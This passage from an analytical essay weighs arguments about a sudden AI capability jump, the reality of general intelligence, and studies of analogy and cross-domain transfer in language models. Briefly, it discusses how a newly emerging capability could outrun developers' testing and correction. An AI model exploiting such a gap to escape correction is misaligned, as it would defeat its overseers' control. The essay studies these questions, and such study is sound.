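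| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |

Raising the accuracy of copying from 50% to 80% adds three people to the chain, and raising it from 95% to 99% adds eighty. Ngo cites work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland that found an effect of this kind. It is one reason he gives 40% to the explanation that culture was of little use to other species until their other skills were good enough. He gives 45% to the explanation closest to Christiano's, that evolution neglected culture because it selects among individuals and culture takes several parties (a speaker gains nothing without a listener). He gives the remaining 15% to the possibility that cultural skills were too complex to evolve easily. He calls these figures very rough. In the copying model, steady improvement in accuracy would look like a sudden rise to someone who measured only the length of the chains, much as with Bostrom's two-part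 system.

Quintin Pope goes further than Henrich and puts the whole jump down to the passing of knowledge between generations, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023). An animal learns throughout its life, but when it dies, what it learned is lost and only its genes carry over. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small learning updates a second. In a 20-year generation, that comes to

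2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

for every single step that evolution takes. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reached the next generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. The exact figure shouldn't carry much weight, because it treats one update in one brain as equal to a generation of selection across a whole population, and nobody knows how to convert between them. The idea behind it is plausible all the same. Animals had been doing a vast amount of learning that went to waste, and humans began to save some of it.

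AI developers don't waste learning on that scale. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, instead of training millions of small ones and deleting them. Pope concludes that AI can't make a comparable jump by preserving wasted learning, and that human evolution therefore gives no reason to expect a sharp left turn. He compares people who cite evolution as evidence for one to carmakers who fear that their own cars will explode because a rival company used landmines as hubcaps.

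Pope's conclusion depends on whether he has found the real cause, which is far from settled. Other animals pass on some of what they learn. Young chimpanzees learn by watching their mothers, and in some parts of a monkey's cortex about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey makes a hand movement and when it sees another monkey make the same one. If apes could already imitate, the lack of a channel between generations may not have held them back. Language, fire or trade might have mattered more. In Pope's defence, an ape that copies a movement doesn't learn why it works, which makes the movement hard to improve.

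Byrnes thinks Pope has explained only part of the process. Scientists have to produce ideas and pass them on, but they also have to pick out the good ones and build on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, although no new data went in. They can do this because they have a sense of which ideas are coherent. Early language models were already good at taking in and passing on ideas. In January 2025, Byrnes thought that publicly available models could do very little of the rest, because whatever a model worked out in one conversation didn't change what it knew in the next. He expects that AI systems able to do all of it could go arbitrarily far beyond existing human knowledge.

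This gap is a problem for Pope because it looks much like the bottleneck he describes. Models do a lot of reasoning while people use them, and much of it is lost when the conversation ends, just as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. Developers can feed some of this reasoning back into training, and if they did so a little more with each new model, the gains would be gradual.

Pope accepts that AI might still improve very fast if AI systems took over AI research or collected new data for themselves, for instance by running biology experiments. He expects either change to be less abrupt than the rise of culture and to leave more room for testing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, thinks both are very similar to culture, since humans also work out better ways to teach each other and prepare the material from which their children learn. If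 AI did the same with many fast copies at once, he sees no reason why the speed-up would be small.

Mowshowitz also objects to the claim that evolution is no evidence at all. If humans had gained their power steadily over millions of years, people would have counted that against a sharp left turn, so the jump that did happen must count at least slightly in favour. In his reply to Mowshowitz, Pope says that two cases can look alike on the surface and have entirely different causes, in which case nobody should draw lessons from one about the other. In the language of probability, he is claiming that

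P(sharp left turn | human jump, its cause) = P(sharp left turn | its cause)

so that anyone who knows the cause learns nothing more from the jump. That would be correct if we knew the cause and knew that AI development lacked it. We don't know either with much confidence, so the human case remains some evidence, though it is weaker than Soares and Yudkowsky take it to be.

### Are humans general at all?

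Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, rejects the assumption in this debate that general intelligence exists. On a podcast in December 2025, when he was leaving Meta, he said that humans feel general but that this is an illusion, as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said that people are very bad at chess compared with machines, because they can't hold enough possible continuations in memory. He also noted that computers have done calculus for decades, while robots still can't do what any cat can. In an earlier talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called human intelligence "quite specialized" and the term artificial general intelligence a misnomer.

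Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he thinks that brains and today's large AI models can in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He is impressed that a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, as well as science and the Boeing 747.

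The theorem that Hassabis mentions is often used to argue that a general learner is impossible. David Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996, and with William Macready a version for search in 1997. For learning, it states that if every possible rule connecting questions to answers is equally likely, any two learning methods A and B do equally well, on average, on questions they haven't seen:

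Σ (error of A on unseen questions, given f) = Σ (error of B on unseen questions, given f)

where the sum runs over every possible rule f. A method that does better under some rules must do worse under others.

This matters less than it seems to, as a small example shows. Over ten days, two forecasters each make nine predictions of whether the next day will be wet or dry. One always predicts the same weather as today, and the other always predicts the opposite. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of wet and dry days. Averaged over all of them, both forecasters get exactly 4.5 of the nine predictions right, as the theorem requires. Now suppose the seasons are long, so the weather changes at most once in the ten days. Only 20 sequences remain, and across these the first forecaster gets 8.1 predictions right on average and the second 0.9.

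Most of the sequences that the theorem averages over contain nothing to learn. Among all strings of wet and dry days of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand can come from a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. The real world is much more orderly. The same law of gravity applies to apples and moons, and the same growth equation describes Hinton's compost heap and his atom bomb. A learner that favors simple patterns that recur in many places can do well across physics, biology and economics, but in exchange it does badly in disordered worlds unlike ours.

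Specialized systems can still beat a general reasoner in their own niches. Yudkowsky gives an extreme example in which someone picks a long random string, publishes only a scrambled version of it, and writes a trivial program that stores the original. The program can produce the original string, which no superintelligence could work out from the scrambled version. But it is useless for anything else, so it doesn't show that the difference between humans and chimpanzees is an illusion.

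LeCun and Hassabis partly disagree about what "general" means. LeCun measures human abilities against every possible task, and by that standard humans are certainly specialised. Hassabis compares what people can do with what their ancestors had to do. His appeal to computability is the weaker of his two arguments, because a home computer from 1980 could also compute anything computable if it had unlimited time and memory. His point about the 747 is more relevant to AI risk. The argument for catastrophe requires only a system that can learn enough of the fields that give power over people, and humans learned that much with brains that are bad at chess. LeCun separately objects that an intelligent system needn't want to dominate anyone. He and his colleagues have also proposed building specialised AI instead of general AI.

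### A threshold or a matter of degree

Even if generality is real, it could have arrived all at once or little by little. Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that a system either has it or doesn't, and compared it to Turing-completeness in computers. A Turing-complete machine can perform a few basic operations that, with enough memory, let it run any program that any other computer can run. A machine that falls just short of Turing-completeness can't do this, however elaborate it is.

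Ruthenis thinks minds have a similar property. People can take a group of things that behave in a regular way, treat the group as one new object, and reason about that object by its own rules. For example, they can treat a series of chess moves as a strategy, or a mass of traders as a market. They can do this repeatedly, using pen and paper when memory runs out, so he believes humans could in principle understand any orderly system. If generality came in degrees, he would expect octopuses to succeed with plans that no person could follow. But people always seem able to work out what an animal is trying to do.

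Ruthenis argues that the language models of 2023 were still below the threshold. In his account, they had a huge stock of routines with blanks to fill in. A model could do a sum with a nonsense variable name because it had a routine for variables and put the new name in the blank. It could not make new routines. If training produced a component that could, this component might be weak at first and have little effect on behaviour. Developers would go on testing and correcting the old routines, and their methods would fail once the new component took over. Ruthenis accepts that humans needed many thousands of years to turn modern brains into a civilisation, but he fears that an AI with far more computing power than it needs could make the same transition within a single training run.

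His comparison with computers can also support the opposite conclusion. Even extremely simple systems can be Turing-complete, such as Rule 110, in which a row of black and white cells changes step by step according to each cell's neighbours. Nobody gained sudden power from Turing-complete machines, and computers became useful through decades of improvement in speed, memory and software. If minds are similar, AI systems may have passed the threshold years ago without anyone noticing. Critics also point out that people once thought playing strategic games, using language and making art would each require some core of general intelligence, but engineers built systems that could do each of these without finding such a core.

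There may also be a threshold that systems approach smoothly. Suppose that every new idea leads on average to r further ideas. One idea then produces a total of 1/(1 − r) ideas, including the original, by the same formula as for copied skills. The total is 2 when r is 0.5, 5 when r is 0.8 and 10 when r is 0.9, and it has no limit when r reaches 1. A steady rise in r would therefore bring larger and larger returns and then a real break. Anyone who could measure r would have plenty of warning, and the critics' smooth progress would not rule out Ruthenis's jump. It is uncertain whether r could stay near 1 for long, since easy ideas run out.

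Recent AI progress looks more gradual. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in 2026 that their reasoning keeps getting more general, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. He added that he would probably have called today's models artificial general intelligence if he had seen them seven years earlier.

The AI discoveries of 2026 are a further problem for Ruthenis, who held that a system below the threshold couldn't contribute anything really new to science, and that one above it would be a mortal danger. If those discoveries required true generality, AI systems have crossed the threshold and people can still switch them off. If they didn't, a system can do valuable research without crossing it. The discoveries may still fit his view, because he allowed that a model might make a discovery just by filling the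 gap between ideas that people already had. Researchers can look into how wide that gap was in each case.

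## Can language models recognise the same structure in distant domains?

The argument depends on AI systems being able to match relations between distant fields. A language model that completes an analogy correctly may have matched the relations, or it may have repeated a comparison from its training text. GPT-4 could have produced its answer about the compost heap and the atom bomb either way. A model that only repeats comparisons is of little use in a field where nobody has made any, so it poses less danger there.

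To tell the two apart, researchers need problems that keep the relations of a familiar problem but change everything else that a model might recognise. They also have to check that the model knows the relevant facts, and that it can't find the answer by a shortcut, such as picking the option that shares the most words with the question. They should also test people on the same problems, because the changes may have made the problems harder for everyone.

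The two explanations may overlap. Holyoak (2025), in *Have humans lost their analogical edge?*, points out that human language is full of analogies and metaphors, so a model that predicts text well has probably picked up some of their structure. On his view, a model's skill at analogy is real but "parasitic" on the people who wrote the text.

### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They invented one of the tasks, the digit matrix, so GPT-3 could not have seen it before. The solver has to find the rule behind a three-by-three grid of numbers and fill in the last cell. GPT-3 scored higher than the average of 40 students on every type of matrix, although the best student got every problem right.

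GPT-3 also beat the average of 57 students on letter-string puzzles, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised in the 1980s. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. The types of puzzle that were hard for students tended to be hard for GPT-3 too (a correlation of 0.7). In one variant, the solver had to apply the rule to something other than letters. For example, if a b c becomes a b d, then "cold cool warm" should become "cold cool hot". GPT-3 did well on these problems.

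The internet has plenty of text in alphabetical order, so Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, told GPT-3 to use an alphabet with a made-up order. The table shows a standard problem next to one with the same structure in their alphabet.

| | Standard alphabet | Shuffled alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the letters (the parts needed here) | a b c d e … i j k l m … | x y l k w … t n j r q … |
| Example | a b c d → a b c e | x y l k → x y l w |
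| Question | i j k l → ? | t n j r → ? |
| Answer | i j k m | t n j q |

A solver who falls back on the ordinary alphabet will answer t n j s.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, tried this more systematically with three OpenAI models and 136 people. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. People got 75% of the simple problems right overall and did about as well with the altered alphabets as with the normal one. GPT-3 got 49% and GPT-4 got 45%, and both did worse when the alphabet changed, especially with symbols. GPT-4 could follow the new order, since it was right at least 99% of the time when asked which letter came after another.

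In a larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), the same pair changed the digit matrices by either moving the blank cell from its usual place in the bottom right corner or replacing the digits with symbols.

| | Original matrices | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
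| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

Neither explanation fully fits these results. If the models had relied on familiar number sequences, replacing the numbers with symbols should have lowered their scores, but it barely did. However, someone who understands a matrix's rule can use it to fill any cell, and moving the blank lowered GPT-4's score by 33 points, even though it could identify where the blank was. When the blank is in the last cell, the model can solve the puzzle by continuing the text, which is what it is trained to do in pretraining. So GPT-4 may have found the right rule but been able to apply it only when the blank came last.

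Answer order also affected GPT-4's accuracy on the story problems, in which the solver had to decide which of two stories had the same causal structure as a third. In the original team's data, GPT-4 chose correctly in 16 of 18 cases when the right story came first, but in only 11 of 18 when it came second. People's performance also dropped on letter-string problems that combined three complications, such as reversed order and doubled letters. They got 26% right, and GPT-4 got about 20%.

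Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabets had tested counting. To solve these problems, a model has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to count badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it used code to look up the positions, and its scores did not differ significantly from those of about 200 people. They also found that 46% of its errors followed a valid alternative rule (for example, changing the last letter to "e"), compared with 39% of human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

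The reply shows that GPT-4 could find the relation in an alphabet it had never seen, which is hard to explain by memorisation. It is weaker evidence that counting was the problem, because the version without code had to answer immediately, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning first. Either change might have helped. GPT-4 had also been nearly perfect at naming the next letter.

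Models that write out their reasoning can still fail on harder analogy problems. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, tested two early models trained to reason at length. On a standard set of matrix problems, OpenAI's o3-mini got 86.6% right and DeepSeek's R1 got 80.6%. On a version with longer rules, larger ranges of values and simulated uncertainty about what each cell contained, their scores fell to 17.0% and 23.2%. Because the harder version added this uncertainty, we can't attribute the whole fall to trouble with relations.

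### What happens inside a model

Researchers can also look for the relations in a model's internal numbers. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called a representation, for every token. Components called attention heads move information between tokens.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) identifies three stages in how Meta's Llama3-70B picks up abstract rules, such as the pattern ABA, in which the third item repeats the first. Attention heads in early layers replace the words with something like the variables A and B, heads in middle layers predict which variable comes next, and heads in late layers retrieve the word that the variable stands for. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports heads of the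 first type in another model. Swapping activity between prompts with different rules confirmed that three heads carried the variable rather than the word. A model that works this way can apply a rule to words it has never seen together, so some of its pattern-finding is more than recall.

Rules like ABA are much simpler than the relations in most analogies. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) studied analogies that also require knowledge of the world, such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", which the model should complete with "George Orwell". They tested three open models with 7 to 14 billion weights (Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B). They kept an analogy only if the model knew both facts when asked directly. They excluded it if the model could answer without seeing Jane Austen, because "*1984* is to" alone might suggest Orwell.

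A model could still fail in two ways. It might not work out that the first pair stands for "author of", or it might work this out and not apply it to *1984*. When decoded into words, the representations contained facts about Austen and *1984* whether the model succeeded or failed, but the relation "author of" showed up much less often before a failure.

They then tried to repair the failures. They first replaced the opening pair with another pair of the same kind that the model had used successfully. This should help if the trouble was in extracting the relation, and it corrected 32% to 38% of the errors, depending on the model. For the errors that remained, they copied the representation of the second item ("Jane Austen") into the position of the word "as", so that the relation was available later in the sentence. That corrected another 26% to 38% of what was left. For Gemma-7B, the model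 that gained most, the total was

0.384 + (1 − 0.384) × 0.381 ≈ 62%

of the original errors. The copying figures are for whichever combination of layers worked best, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

Lee and colleagues conclude that applying a relation is often as hard for these models as encoding it. Applying seems easier for people, since Gick and Holyoak's students had more trouble thinking of the fortress story than using it. The comparison is loose because these small models had to answer in a single step. A larger model that first writes down "the relation is author of" may avoid the problem.

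The same study looked at stories with few or no words in common. For each word in one story, the researchers found the word in the other with the most similar representation, and counted the pairs in which each was the other's best match:

alignment = mutual best matches ÷ number of tokens in the shorter story

In one example, "water" paired with "air" and "house" with "lungs". Structure mapping predicts this one-to-one pairing. When a model picked the right story, that story aligned better with the original than a decoy that shared the original's nouns. When it picked the wrong one, the decoy usually aligned better. These failures resemble those of people misled by surface similarity.

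Two other studies examined how training produces such alignment. Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, proved that when a simplified model is trained on the facts that two things are alike and that one has a certain property, its representations of the two become more similar and it extends the property to the other. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, trained models on artificial tasks and found a similar alignment, followed by a separate step that applies the mapping. Whether the ability appeared depended heavily on the training data, the settings and the size of the model, so a capable model won't necessarily have it for every pair of fields.

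### Matching shapes in distant domains

In November 2026, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, looked for shared structure between domains that a model keeps far apart. They began with words for states of water, such as "icy water" and "steam", and temperatures in degrees. For each concept they computed a vector, v, by averaging the model's representations over texts about the concept and subtracting the average over other texts. They then calculated "moves" between concepts, such as

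m(icy → boiling) = v(boiling) − v(icy)

and measured how much every move differed from every other move in the same domain:

distance = 1 − cos(m₁, m₂)

If the two domains have the same internal shape, they should rank these distances in the same order. For example, if going from icy to boiling water is more like going from cold to hot than from cool to warm, then going from 1 °C to 100 °C should be more like going from 8 °C to 55 °C than from 15 °C to 35 °C. In Google's small Gemma-2-2b model, the rank correlation between the two domains was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers shuffled the labels 5,000 times, the correlation averaged 0.31 and hardly ever came near 0.62. The agreement came from how the concepts were arranged relative to one another rather than from a single "hotter" direction shared by both domains, since the matching moves pointed in almost unrelated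 directions.

The researchers repeated this with three common English metaphors: argument is war, ideas are food, and importance is size. They used only literal texts, so "attack" meant an armed assault and "digest" meant what a stomach does. The two sides of each metaphor still had similar shapes, and the main results held up in two larger models, OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B. The result for the food metaphor was the weakest, and at one layer it was no longer statistically significant when they removed a single poor pair.

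This is good evidence that models store relational structure across distant domains, and it fits Hinton's idea that compression leads them to do so, but it is poor evidence that they find new analogies. English speakers often talk of attacking positions and defending claims, and although the researchers kept such phrases out of their own texts, they appeared throughout the models' pretraining data. Cowley and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't shown that the models use the shared arrangement when reasoning.

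In the study, the researchers compared five professions role by role, so that a doctor, patient and clinic matched a lawyer, client and law firm. Oddly, only 2 of the 10 pairs of professions aligned clearly. The researchers think this is probably because professions are too similar. The average similarity between the concepts of two professions was 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.37 to 0.64 for the two sides of the metaphors, so other resemblances may have obscured the roles. If this explanation is right, researchers could use such figures to measure the distance between the domains of an analogy, at least for a particular model. The literature on human transfer has no agreed scale for this distance.

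### How stronger models do on far analogies

Most of these internal studies use small models, because researchers need full access to the weights. Stronger models do much better at recognising analogous stories. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) had models score 20 short narratives by how closely each paralleled another narrative. The right answers illustrated the same proverb as that narrative, and some wrong ones shared surface details with it. In one matching pair, the first story is about a business owner looking back on early struggles, and the second is about a village presenter who becomes stronger with each obstacle.

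OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 both scored 0.82 on a 0-to-1 measure of ranking quality, while Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights scored 0.35. Given one matching and one non-matching story, the two strong models ranked them correctly 89% of the time, and the Llama models did no better than chance. The gap suggests that results from small models are a poor guide to what larger ones can do. The matches included both near and far analogies, so the scores don't measure performance on far analogies alone.

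In October 2026, *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) introduced a harder test made up of 200 coloured-grid puzzles, most of them based on an everyday object or a physical process. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, each showing the grid before and after a change, and has to draw the "after" grid for a new case. In one puzzle, teal cells are ice, red cells are hot water and blue cells are cold water. Ice melts only where it touches hot water, and the final number of blue cells equals the number of ice and hot water cells combined. Nobody tells the solver that the puzzle is about melting. Other puzzles involve pulleys, shadows, candles on a cake and the outline of a cat.

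The researchers gave the puzzles to 80 undergraduates and to four models from late 2025. The table shows the scores when every cell had to be correct and when minor slips were allowed.

| | Every cell correct | Minor slips allowed |
|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 58% | 69% |
| GPT 5.2 | 48% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7% | 9% |

The people had one try at each puzzle, while a model got credit if any of its 12 tries succeeded, so the gap would have been wider if both had the same number of tries. On the strict measure, GPT 5.2 scored about 10 points below people in a puzzle-by-puzzle comparison, and the margin of error puts the gap between 3 and 17 points.

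The pulley puzzles are the best evidence that analogy was part of the difficulty. When asked what the grids represented, Gemini 3 Pro recognised pulleys every time and solved 67% of these puzzles, while GPT 5.2 never recognised them and solved none. Among the students, recognising the right object and drawing the right grid were only moderately correlated (0.39). Some solved a puzzle without the analogy, and others saw the analogy but drew the grid incorrectly. Only one of six students solved a puzzle based on Kepler's second law of planetary motion, though it requires no astronomy if the solver notices that an area stays the same.

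Other features of the test may exaggerate the gap. Where several rules fitted the examples, the designers counted only the one that people find most natural as correct, which favours people. One author marked all the answers by hand. The models ran on their default reasoning settings and had to write out each grid directly, without using code. GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were equally good at matching stories, yet GPT 5.2 solved nearly seven times as many puzzles. That difference probably has more to do with grids or settings than with analogy. The scores may also understate what current models can do, because all four models were about a year old when the results appeared.

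Chen and colleagues then tried a more elaborate procedure. Gemini 3 Pro proposed what a grid might represent and moved on to related ideas, and GPT 5.2 turned these ideas into code and checked the code against the examples. The procedure solved 9 of 17 puzzles, chosen mainly because the models rarely or never solved them alone. So some of the failures came from how the models searched for an analogy, and better search can recover part of the missing ability without retraining.

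### Worked examples from another field

If a model can use an analogy supplied to it, solved problems from one field might help it in another. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, using models with 3 to 32 billion weights, five logic tests and one school mathematics test. For each question, a search program picked solved problems from a different test and added them to the prompt. The researchers then compared the model's scores with and without these examples.

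Larger models usually did better when given examples from other domains. With examples from a test of formal proofs, the score of Google's Gemma3-27B on puzzles about putting objects in order rose from 77.7% to 90.0%. Even school mathematics problems raised its score on those puzzles by 7 to 12 points. The smallest Gemma, with 4 billion weights, sometimes did much worse with examples than without them. Its score on the same puzzles fell by almost 20 points when the search program chose examples by shared words. The researchers suggest that a model has to reach a certain size before it can use the reasoning in an example without the example's subject interfering.

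The researchers attribute the gains to examples whose reasoning filled in a missing step. They may be right, but the study doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that any worked example reminds a model to reason carefully. The source of the examples did matter. On questions from law school admission tests, Gemma3-27B gained 2 to 6 points with examples from one set of logic problems and lost 1 to 2 with examples from another. In mathematics, no source raised the score by more than half a point, though the model already got 93% right. The five logic tests are also more alike than a tumour and a fortress are, so most of this is closer to near transfer than to far transfer.

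### Noticing without a question

These experiments support a modest version of the argument's first step. Language models can match relations across domains that share few words, and GPT-4 could do so with material too strange to have memorised. But they do it unreliably, and small changes in layout caused errors in models as late as GPT-4. In nearly all the tests, the model was also given both halves of the analogy, or at least told that there was a pattern to find, like Gick and Holyoak's students after the hint. ARCANA comes closest to testing whether a model can notice an analogy by itself, because the solver has to come up with melting ice or pulleys unaided, but it still starts with the information that every puzzle has a hidden rule.

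Researchers could run a version of the original experiment on language models. They would need a new pair of problems, because the fortress and tumour problems appear with their solution in many psychology texts. They would place the first problem among unrelated material in a long prompt, then compare how often the model solved the second with and without a hint. This test would still be easier than most real cases, in which the useful comparison is somewhere in the model's training data and nothing in the prompt points to it. The existing experiments also leave open whether training a model in one field makes it better in another, because none of them involved further training of a capable general model.

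Low scores on such tests would be only partly reassuring. On ARCANA, the average student solved 58% of the puzzles, but 93.5% of the puzzles were solved by at least two students, because different people saw different things. GPT 5.2 also solved more puzzles in total across two kinds of prompt than with either alone. Someone who can run a model thousands of times and check the results can tolerate many missed analogies, as long as the model sometimes finds a good one.

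## Does improvement in one domain spread to others?

Each new generation of language models tends to beat the last at mathematics, programming, law and medicine together. This pattern is consistent with the second step of the argument, that a general system will master fields in which nobody trained it, but does not establish it. If developers work on a model's mathematics and its legal reasoning in the same year, both scores will go up whether or not either improvement helped the other. To find out whether mathematics helps law, researchers have to train a model on mathematics alone and then test it on law. The results of such experiments support somewhat different conclusions than the rising scores do.

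### One factor behind many scores

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, however different the tests look. He suggested that a single general ability was responsible. The general factor is the single statistical dimension that best accounts for differences in test-takers' scores across many tests. In people, it typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance. Researchers can calculate it for AI too, treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks (standard sets of questions) as the tests.

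Suppose that many models take two maths tests and two coding tests, and that their scores have these correlations:

| | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Coding 1 | Coding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Maths 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Coding 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Coding 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

Rescale each test so that its variance is 1, which makes the total variance 4. Then combine the tests into one score by giving each test i a weight wᵢ, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. If rᵢⱼ is the correlation between tests i and j, the variance of the combined score is

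Σ wᵢwⱼrᵢⱼ

summed over every cell of the table. The general factor is the combination with the largest variance. Here it gives every test a weight of ½, so its variance is a quarter of the sum of the cells:

¼ × 12 = 3, and 3 ÷ 4 = 75% of the total

Weights of ½ for the maths tests and −½ for the coding tests produce a second factor with a variance of 0.6, or 15% of the total. A model scores high on this factor if it is better at maths than at coding. Differences between the two maths tests and between the two coding tests make up the remaining 10%. If the four tests were uncorrelated, no combination could account for more than 25% of the variance.

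Real benchmark results look much like this table. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sorted benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other, and calculated how similarly each pair ranked the models tested on both. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. So a model's rank in coding predicts its rank in maths nearly as well as another maths test would.

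Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, calculated the general factor for 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school maths, competition maths, short programs and graduate-level science. The factor explained 90% of the variance in scores (4.50 out of a possible 5), far more than it does in people.

The first factor's share seems to have fallen since. On four of the benchmarks, it was 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among four released after developers began training models to reason at length. The last figure is very weak evidence. Four models can differ from their average in at most three independent ways, so even random scores would produce a sizeable first factor, and Krakauer accepts that the data can't confirm a second one. The fall between the two earlier periods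 is better supported. On all five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 77%, though with only seven models in each period.

Krakauer also thinks the general factor hides trade-offs. Once he subtracted it, most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that models gain in one ability partly at the expense of another. The average doesn't support this, because the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. When all five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, what remains of a model's five scores must add up to about zero, so a model that is above its general level on one benchmark has to be below it on others. If the remainders are about equally variable, arithmetic alone gives an average correlation of

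−1 ÷ (5 − 1) = −0.25

Once general ability is accounted for, competition maths scores still correlated with graduate science scores (0.59), and school maths scores with scores on writing short programs (0.53), so there may be separate abilities as well as the general one.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a different second dimension in a larger set of benchmarks, where the general factor accounts for about half the variance. Models that score high on this second dimension are good at long tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and the hardest maths. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". The dimension was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores from similar models. But it matches Anthropic's known focus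 on coding agents, which did not also make its models exceptional at advanced maths.

### Why scores might rise together without transfer

The simplest alternative explanation is general progress. Models from 2019 are bad at everything and models from 2025 are good at most things, so any two benchmarks that include both will rank them alike. Krakauer's data make it possible to work out how much this matters. Release date accounts for 47% of the variance in scores on the school maths benchmark and 72% on the graduate science one. If the two had nothing in common except that both improved over time, their correlation would still be

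√0.47 × √0.72 ≈ 0.58

When Krakauer removed the time trend, the correlation between these two benchmarks was 0.47, and the general factor's share across all five fell from 90% to 77%. Progress over time therefore explains only part of the general factor.

Removing the trend still leaves other common causes. Two models released in the same month may differ in size, computing power and spending on training data. A richer developer can buy better data for law, medicine and coding separately, and its model will be ahead in all of them. Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and a model trained on more of it will know more about many subjects without having carried anything from one to another.

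The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can arise without a general ability if every test draws on many small, unrelated skills. Suppose each test uses a random 70% of a large stock of such skills. Any two tests will share about half the stock (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%), and their scores will have a correlation of about 0.7, close to Epoch AI's figures. Improving one small skill would then raise many scores slightly, but a developer could not raise them all by improving a single ability.

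Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world from a "contingent" one. In the deep world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it brings gains on all of them. In the contingent world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they do so because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. "Claudiness", the tendency of Claude models to do well on agentic tasks but relatively poorly on vision and maths, is a little evidence for the contingent world. So is developers' spending on training data for particular industries, which they would need less if skills spread by themselves.

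The distinction affects how fast AI systems progress more than how broad their abilities eventually become. A developer in the contingent world could still build a system that is excellent at hacking, persuasion and biology by training it in each. The developer would at least know which abilities to expect, as with Ngo's task-based approach.

### What success in many domains cannot establish

Even a strong general factor describes only the tests that went into it. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, treats this as a question of projectibility, or whether observed cases justify a conclusion about unobserved ones. The term comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who imagined two hypotheses about emeralds. One is that all emeralds are green. The other is that an emerald is green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far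 fits both hypotheses, and examining more before that date can't settle which is right.

Benchmark results are similarly ambiguous. A model that passes tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning may have a general ability, or it may just be good at short, self-contained questions in a familiar format. Both explanations predict the same scores on all four tests, but different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires finding and comparing current cases. Adding a fifth subject with the same kind of question would not show which explanation is right.

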